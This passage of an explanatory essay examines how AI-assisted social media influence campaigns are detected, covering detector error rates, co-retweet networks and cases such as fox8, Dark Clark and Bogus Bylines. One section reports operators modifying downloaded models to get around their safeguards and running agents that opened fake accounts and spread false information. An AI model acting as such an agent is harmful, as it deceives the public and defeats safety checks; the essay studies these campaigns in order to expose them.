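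*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) extends the idea by adding up scores across users and topics as well as over time. Grimme used GPT to write artificial messages, placed them in real streams of posts and compared several detectors. The best was RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that researchers often train as a classifier. Adding up RoBERTa's scores revealed clear patterns from the planted campaigns. Grimme then applied the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity across users, time periods and emerging topics.

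The planted campaigns are the stronger evidence because Grimme knew which messages were artificial. Nobody has a complete list of the AI-written posts in the election data, so campaigns there are much harder to distinguish from clusters of errors.

Adding up scores cancels out random errors but not errors that occur together. Suppose that in another hour there is no campaign, but a charity asks its supporters to post a formal statement that a person wrote, and 200 of that hour's 1,000 posts contain it. If the detector wrongly flags 40% of these because of their style, it will flag 80 of them and 80 of the other 800, for a total of 160, the same as with the campaign. Sorting by topic would make the error look even more like a campaign, because all the charity's posts are about the same thing.

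Estimates of trends over several months have a similar weakness. If a detector flags a share *f* of all posts, including a share *r* of AI posts and a share *e* of human ones, the estimated share of AI posts is (*f* − *e*) / (*r* − *e*). With the rates in the example, flagging 13% of posts implies that AI wrote 5% of them. But if people's style changes as the election approaches and the error rate on human posts rises from 10% to 13%, the detector will also flag 13% of posts when AI wrote none. Researchers can check for this by having people label a fresh sample each month, but people are poor at recognising AI text. A safer check is to run the detector on posts about an earlier election, written before language models were widely available, because almost every flag must then be an error.

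Even a real increase in AI text may not come from a campaign. Many people use language models to translate or polish their writing, and a detector may correctly flag their posts as AI text although nothing about them is deceptive.

Co-retweets can help here because they don't depend on who wrote the text. If the accounts behind a cluster of apparent AI posts also retweet the same obscure posts on other subjects, a shared writing tool can't fully explain the pattern. The two methods can also find different parts of a campaign, because AI-text detectors can't score accounts that only retweet, and co-retweet networks leave out accounts that only write original posts.

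## How AI-assisted campaigns on social platforms were found

Most known AI-assisted campaigns were found because an operator made a mistake or a company checked records that outsiders can't see. No one has reported discovering any of the campaigns in the table below through its retweets.

The first row is based on Yang and Menczer's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) and the second on OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) and NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) cover the next two operations. The New York Times investigated the AI agents, and The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) summarises the findings. X announced the last case itself,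 according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*.

| Campaign | What AI did | What exposed it | Retweet trace | Operator | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox8 (2023) | Wrote posts and replies | ChatGPT refusals that the accounts posted by accident | Accounts retweeted each other; nobody measured co-retweets | Unknown | 74 followers per account on average |
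| Burke Institute (August 2026) | Wrote promotional posts and replies, made logos | AI-generated posts that OpenAI investigated | Some Telegram channels shared the institute's posts | Very likely people in Russia; organisation unknown | Few views per post; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers |
| Dark Clark (October 2026) | Mostly wrote reports to superiors | ChatGPT accounts | None reported | People in Russia; organisation unknown | News in Peru and Poland, and a politician's response |
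| Bogus Bylines (October 2026) | Polished articles, wrote pitches and comments | ChatGPT accounts | None reported | Apparently a contractor in Iran; name unknown | Almost 100 articles; comments drew little engagement |
| Agents from China and Iran (September 2026) | Opened and ran accounts | US intelligence and security experts | None reported | State-backed groups, according to those investigators | Not reported |
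| IntelEye, Israel (September 2026) | Ran accounts and wrote comments | The same investigators | None reported | IntelEye, which disputes the purpose | About 1,000 working accounts |
| Suspected Chinese accounts on X (August 2026) | Not shown | X's own investigation | None disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The retweet column is nearly empty partly because these campaigns used methods that don't produce retweets, such as emails to schools and comments under other people's posts.

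### How the fox8 accounts gave themselves away

The fox8 case is now mainly of historical interest, because its operator made a mistake that is easy to avoid. When ChatGPT refused a request in early 2023, it usually described itself "as an AI language model". Some automated accounts posted these refusals as if they were ordinary posts. Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for the phrase and found 12,226 posts by 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100 of these accounts, 76 seemed to belong to people quoting or retweeting ChatGPT's output, and the other 24 looked like bots.

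Several of the bots linked to the same three websites, which posed as news outlets. One was fox8.news, which has no connection to the real broadcaster at fox8.com. All three sites shared a server address and were registered within two days in February 2023. Yang and Menczer found 1,140 accounts that linked to at least one of them.

The comparison group is the 7,972 accounts that used the phrase but weren't part of fox8. Together with the 1,140 fox8 accounts, they make up all 9,112 accounts that posted the phrase, so every fox8 account must have posted it. The count therefore excludes any account that promoted the same websites but never posted a refusal. The sample also suggests that about 2,200 of the 9,112 accounts were bots, so fox8 may include only about half of the bots that posted the phrase.

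The fox8 accounts behaved like a group. Each followed about 13 others in the network, a number that varied much less than in real communities. Retweets connected 1,058 of the accounts, or 93%, in a single network. Replies were about 12 times as likely between two fox8 accounts as between two accounts in the comparison group, and retweets showed a similar pattern.

A co-retweet network would probably have linked many of them too. The accounts averaged more than 50 retweets and quotes each, well above the minimum of ten that Pacheco and colleagues used, and often retweeted the same cryptocurrency accounts. However, real cryptocurrency enthusiasts also retweet those accounts, and a researcher would have needed a reason to collect posts about cryptocurrency, whereas searching for the refusal required no knowledge of the campaign's subject.

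Automated detectors did badly. Botometer, which scores how automated an account seems, rated almost all of the fox8 accounts as human. Yang and Menczer then averaged an OpenAI text classifier's scores for each account's posts. This method had an F1 of 0.84 on equal numbers of bots and people, but it flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen accounts. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short messages, such as "thank you" or "amen".

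The study didn't identify the operator. The accounts' posts and the websites suggest the operator wanted to promote cryptocurrency and perhaps spread unwanted software, so fox8 is better evidence of how AI-run accounts behave than of political disinformation.

### Dark Clark and the school event in Peru

Dark Clark, which OpenAI named after the fake persona "Mia Clark", is the best-documented recent example of a campaign that passed a staged story through real news outlets. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind “False Front” Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and OpenAI usually didn't see them use it to create campaign material.

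One report described a scheme involving Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR and Bot Mutiny between them give this route:

| Step | What happened | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In May 2026 the operators pose as Lima's regional education authority and email schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that refer to Bandera | The operators and the schools |
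| 2 | At least one school holds such an event | People at the school |
| 3 | *Extra*, a Peruvian outlet, reports on it | Anyone |
| 4 | A Polish news site reports on it | Anyone |
| 5 | A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggests an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera | Anyone |

A researcher who searched X for this story could find posts sharing the news articles, but not the email. The breaking post might well belong to a politician or a journalist. The story might also pass a fact-check, because a school did hold an event like this, even though readers were misled about who had asked for it.

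The evidence for the first step is weaker than for the rest because it comes from the operators' own reports, and OpenAI warns that they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. The times of their prompts could help check such claims, because an operator who described an event before any newspaper did couldn't have copied it from the news.

The operators' boasting also makes it hard to say who employed them. They claimed credit for a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Earlier investigations had linked that story to a Russian influence network called Politology, which the operators also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, describes this overlap and notes that OpenAI couldn't determine whether one organisation was behind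 both the operation and Politology. The operators may have worked for Politology, or they may have claimed a rival's work to impress a superior.

OpenAI gave Dark Clark a 5 on the Breakout Scale, which rates how far a campaign gets into public discussion from 1 to 6. No other operation that OpenAI has disrupted has scored so high. According to NPR, the score was due to the politician's response. The response is a sign of reach, but it doesn't show how many people read the story or whether anyone changed their mind about Ukraine. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, considers it an open question whether such campaigns influence public opinion, even though AI can increase their quantity and quality.

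### Seven invented journalists

In the Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, the operators used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the US-Iran conflict, then offered them to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), roughly a dozen outlets carried almost 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet, Middle East Monitor, published at least 21 under four of the fake names.

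In this case, the retweet record would point to the wrong people. If Middle East Monitor posted a link to one of its articles on X, that post could easily be both the first known post and the breaking post, even though the outlet was one of the campaign's targets. A co-retweet search would find nothing unless the operators also used accounts to promote the articles.

The operators also wrote batches of social media comments, but these drew little engagement. OpenAI rated the commenting 2 on the Breakout Scale and the articles 4. Across the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years, OpenAI similarly found that those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This is partly because the scale gives higher ratings to campaigns that get into the news, even though a story in a small magazine may have fewer readers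 than a popular post.

If OpenAI is right, though, retweet-based methods work best on the least important campaigns. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have found it much harder to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. AI may therefore be leading campaigns to place their writing in such outlets, which leaves little trace on social media.

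### Agents on downloaded models

The groups that The New York Times investigated used AI for much more of the work. They downloaded Chinese models, modified them to get around safeguards, and used them to build agents, which are programs that can carry out a series of tasks on their own. The agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false information. US officials called this one of the first cases in which agents built on Chinese models handled every stage of a campaign.

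An operator that runs a downloaded model on its own computers doesn't send prompts to an AI company, so OpenAI's way of finding Dark Clark wouldn't work against it. Investigators would have to rely on the accounts' behaviour, on platforms or on intelligence agencies.

IntelEye, one of two Israeli firms in the investigation, agrees that it gave AI agents control of social media accounts and used DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but it disputes the purpose. Its co-founder said it had bought 10,000 accounts, of which about 1,000 worked. The agents commented on other people's posts, but he said they had little success. According to the investigation, the accounts posted both for and against Benjamin Netanyahu before an Israeli election to manipulate the debate. The Jerusalem Post quotes the company's reply that this was defensive research into how people could misuse such models.

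Posting on both sides could be a test, an attempt to inflame an argument, or the work of a service that sells to any client. A contract, a payment or the instructions to the agents might show which it was, but even a perfect record of every comment wouldn't.

### X's statement on 200,000 accounts

In August 2026, X said it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of these had posted in ways that could manipulate the debate over American AI and energy policy, for instance by saying that data centres push up household electricity bills. X didn't explain what the other accounts were doing, why it suspected China, or how many people had seen the posts. It said it had suspended the accounts that broke its rules.

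X's statement doesn't show that the accounts used AI. Some posted cartoon-like pictures of data centre owners getting rich, which an image model or a person could easily have made. Headlines such as *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026) make the attribution sound more certain than the word "suspected" does.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported a similar campaign in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). It called one of the two groups of ChatGPT accounts "Data Center Bandwagon". The users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese, often asked for English text, and used VPNs, which hide a user's real location. Nobody has published evidence that connects these accounts to the network that X found. Anyone who wants to slow down American data centres might push the same complaints, and many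 Americans make them sincerely.

OpenAI and X could probably check this. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), likely Chinese users asked ChatGPT to extract usernames from text and turn them into X links. Some of those usernames may belong to people the users planned to reply to, but X could easily check whether any are among the 200,000 accounts.

Both companies also have a stake in this debate, since OpenAI depends on data centres and Elon Musk, who owns X, has AI interests. That is a good reason to want evidence that others can examine, though it doesn't make the companies' findings wrong.

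### Who can see what

| | What they can see | What it can establish | What they usually miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Posts, retweets, follower lists, websites | That accounts or sites are connected | Who controls them |
| AI companies | Prompts, drafts and account logs of their own users | What users were trying to do, and which projects they worked on | Work done by hand or with another company's model |
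| Platforms | Network addresses, devices, contact details, payments, deleted posts | That the same people control several accounts | Plans made elsewhere, and who paid for them |

The Burke Institute case shows how much prompts can add to the evidence available to outsiders. The institute described itself as an "expert community" based in Israel. Outsiders could have found its website suspicious, since 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked were copied from elsewhere. One article called Germany's former governing coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the word for "traffic light" in Russian and some other Slavic languages. This strongly suggests machine translation, but it doesn't show who ran the site.

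A dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the US and other countries had a looser public connection to the institute. Some occasionally posted about it or shared its posts, as a genuine supporter might. OpenAI could see that one ChatGPT user had made logos for all of these channels, repeatedly asked for summaries of them in Russian, and written material about the institute. Operators had also told ChatGPT to remove any clues that they were Russian, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for that. A co-sharing network might have linked the channels to the institute, but it could not have revealed that instruction.

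Investigators often need evidence from more than one of these sources. The investigation in OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2024) started with clues that Meta had published about a Russian campaign. OpenAI looked for matching activity among its users and found accounts that seemed to belong to a marketing company. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that the same actor returned a year later. The actor had also tried to make videos with other companies' AI tools, so OpenAI's logs covered only part of the work.

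Outsiders can sometimes learn a lot about a campaign without private records. The Citizen Lab's *Research Note* (2026) examines the digital infrastructure of BlackCore, an Israeli company that sells influence operations, and describes how researchers identified one of its campaigns in Angola.

Public signals are also easy to misread. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company, and posts on X claimed that Russian-run accounts had fallen silent in Western political communities. Six of these posts had 6.3 million views in total. People most often cited a chart showing a fall in automated web traffic from Yandex's network. That traffic comes mainly from the program that indexes pages for Yandex's search engine.

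Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found that accounts in communities around the German party AfD published 40,365 posts on the Sunday after the strikes began, 4% fewer than a week earlier. In the previous 11 weeks, their Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38%. This rules out a dramatic collapse in posting, but some of the accounts could still have been Russian, since operators could have used servers elsewhere.

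### From an account to its operator

Tracing an account can at best identify whoever was using it. That person may have been working for an employer, and the employer for a client. Identifying each of them requires different evidence, and the investigations above stopped at different points.

An account's history may lead to the wrong person. IntelEye says it bought its accounts, so their old posts, photographs and friends could belong to strangers. Most fox8 accounts were more than seven years old, far older than ChatGPT. Their operator may also have bought them or taken them over, though it could have kept its own accounts in reserve.

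Real people may also work for a campaign without knowing it. The Dark Clark operators ran a research organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center. They used the "Mia Clark" persona to hire researchers and pay their salaries. Lautman reports that the center published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. An investigator tracing those articles would find real authors with real careers who, as far as OpenAI could tell, did not know they were working for a Russian group.

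In the Burke Institute case, a few people in Israel seem to have represented the institute at conferences and in articles, and OpenAI says it can't determine how they were related to the operators in Russia. Publicly naming them as the operators would be reckless on this evidence.

Contractors make it harder to identify who is behind a campaign. OpenAI thinks a company probably ran Bogus Bylines for a client, but it couldn't name the company. Knowing the country doesn't identify the client, because a firm in Iran could work for the government, a political faction or a private customer. In Angola, BlackCore trained government employees in a course that included launching a supervised influence operation, so the employees, the government and BlackCore all had a part in it.

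Investigators can use payment records to identify people they can't identify from posts. Lautman describes a separate investigation that found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions tied to a man who coordinated Politology's work in the Central African Republic. The invoices are good evidence that the network paid for AI tools, but they don't show what anyone wrote with them, and nobody has established a link between the accounts and Dark Clark. An invoice combined with the prompts from the same account would be much stronger evidence than either alone, but usually only the AI company could match them.

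For the bus rumour, a platform might find that 30 accounts used the same two phones, which would be close to proof of common control. If the phones belonged to a student whom the consultancy had paid in cash, investigators would need a message, a witness or a bank record to trace the accounts beyond the student.

### What X's location label adds

X now shows some information about where an account connects from, which gives outsiders a small part of the platform's data. One of the Bogus Bylines personas, "Ervin B. Hoskins", described himself as an American freelance writer. X labeled his account as connecting through a "West Asia android app", and Instagram listed him as based in Iran. The Straits Times reports both labels from screenshots that OpenAI provided.

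The label was useful here because it contradicted the profile, but it wouldn't have been enough by itself. West Asia also includes Israel, Saudi Arabia and Iraq, and many American journalists work in the region. The wording suggests that X was reporting a regional version of its app, which is less precise than a country. OpenAI had much better evidence, since it could see the operators drafting pitches under seven names.

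The label can make a genuine American who moves abroad, travels or uses a VPN appear foreign, and it can make an operator who uses a VPN or a phone set up in another country appear local. Most importantly, a campaign can hire local people. The researchers at the Social Research Center lived in Latin America, so an accurate label would have shown them as local, consistent with what they believed they were.

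Like other detectors, the label is a poor way to search for rare kinds of accounts. If it wrongly marked as foreign 1% of the 100,000 genuine accounts in a political community, and correctly marked all 200 that were secretly run from abroad, only one in six accounts with a foreign label would be part of the campaign.

The label is more useful for checking a group that a researcher already suspects. If a co-retweet search finds 30 accounts that all claim to live in one English town, the chance that three or more are wrongly labeled as foreign is about one in 300 at the same error rate. This assumes independent errors, which wouldn't hold if, for example, the 30 people were students who had all gone home abroad for the summer.

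### The campaigns that nobody caught

The known cases are a poor guide to AI-assisted campaigns in general, because each detection method finds a particular kind of campaign. Searching posts for AI refusals finds operators who don't check what they post. Yang and Menczer called fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg" and expected later bots to avoid this mistake, since a simple keyword filter would prevent it. OpenAI finds people who use ChatGPT, so it is unsurprising that AI plays a supporting role in many of its cases, while the agents in The New York Times' investigation ran on models that OpenAI doesn't control.

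The sample is probably also biased towards campaigns with careless staff. Linvill thinks the Dark Clark operators used AI to save themselves work, and that this helped get them caught. A more disciplined team could have written its internal reports without AI.

Researchers could estimate how many campaigns go undetected by using a method biologists use to estimate how many animals they have missed. Suppose AI companies expose 30 campaigns in a year, platforms expose 40, and 12 are on both lists. The platforms then caught 12 of the AI companies' 30, or 40%. If they caught the same share of all campaigns, the total would be 100. The two lists contain 58 different campaigns, so both groups would have missed the other 42.

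This method only works if the two searches are independent, but OpenAI began investigating Stop News because of Meta's report. Such tips increase the overlap, which makes the estimated total too low. The method also fails for campaigns that neither search is likely to find, such as one that runs a downloaded model and places its stories by email.

### Counting AI images instead of campaigns

Another way to avoid depending on exposed campaigns is to count AI-generated content, whoever posted it. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, did this for 24.7 million posts about the US presidential election from July to September 2024. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether each image was AI-generated, and trained a classifier to recognise AI text. These methods labelled about 12% of the images and 1.4% of the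 texts as AI-generated.

The figure for images is the more believable of the two. GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.96 in a test with equal numbers of AI and other images, which means an error rate of about 4% if both kinds of mistake were equally common. Correcting for that would lower the share from 12% to about 9%. The real error rate could be higher, because the ordinary pictures in the test came from a general collection of web images, while political posts contain more edited photographs and graphics, which are easier to mistake for AI work.

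The text classifier also had an F1 of 0.96, but it flagged only 1.4% of posts. A 4% error rate on human posts would by itself have produced more flags than that, so the classifier must have made fewer such errors on the real posts than the test suggests. Its error rate on those posts is unknown, and most of the flagged posts could still be mistakes. The 1.4% could also be an underestimate if the classifier missed a lot of AI text.

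A small number of accounts shared most of the AI-generated material. Among accounts that shared at least one AI image, 10% were responsible for 80% of those images. For AI text, 3% of accounts were responsible for the same share. Chen and colleagues would have found some concentration in any type of post, because a few people do most of the posting on X. Most of a detector's mistakes would also involve posts from these heavy users.

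To find the most influential accounts, the researchers used the h-index, a measure of scientists' influence. An account has an h-index of 10 if ten of its AI posts got at least ten retweets each. The top 1% included 128 accounts that posted AI images and 175 that posted AI text. Of the image accounts, 64 leaned right, 24 leaned left and 40 had no clear affiliation, while the text accounts divided almost evenly. About 83% of the image accounts paid for X Premium, so some of their influence may have come from the subscription.

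Botometer also rated these leading accounts as more automated than the rest. That result deserves some caution, since Botometer rated almost every fox8 account as human. It also relied on a data service that closed in 2023, so it couldn't score newer accounts, including any that an operator had created for the election.

AI images, like AI text, aren't necessarily deceptive, and many political ones are jokes that nobody would mistake for photographs. They can also make up a large share of the images posted without getting much of the attention. *The Meme Is the Message* (2024) found that AI visuals about the same election were associated with lower engagement, apart from a slight boost when they were memes.

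Chen and colleagues studied the leading accounts one at a time and list coordination between them as future work. That work could start with a co-retweet network of the accounts that retweeted these leaders. It could show whether some leaders owed their high h-index to the same small group of retweeters, which would be a much better reason for suspicion than the use of AI.
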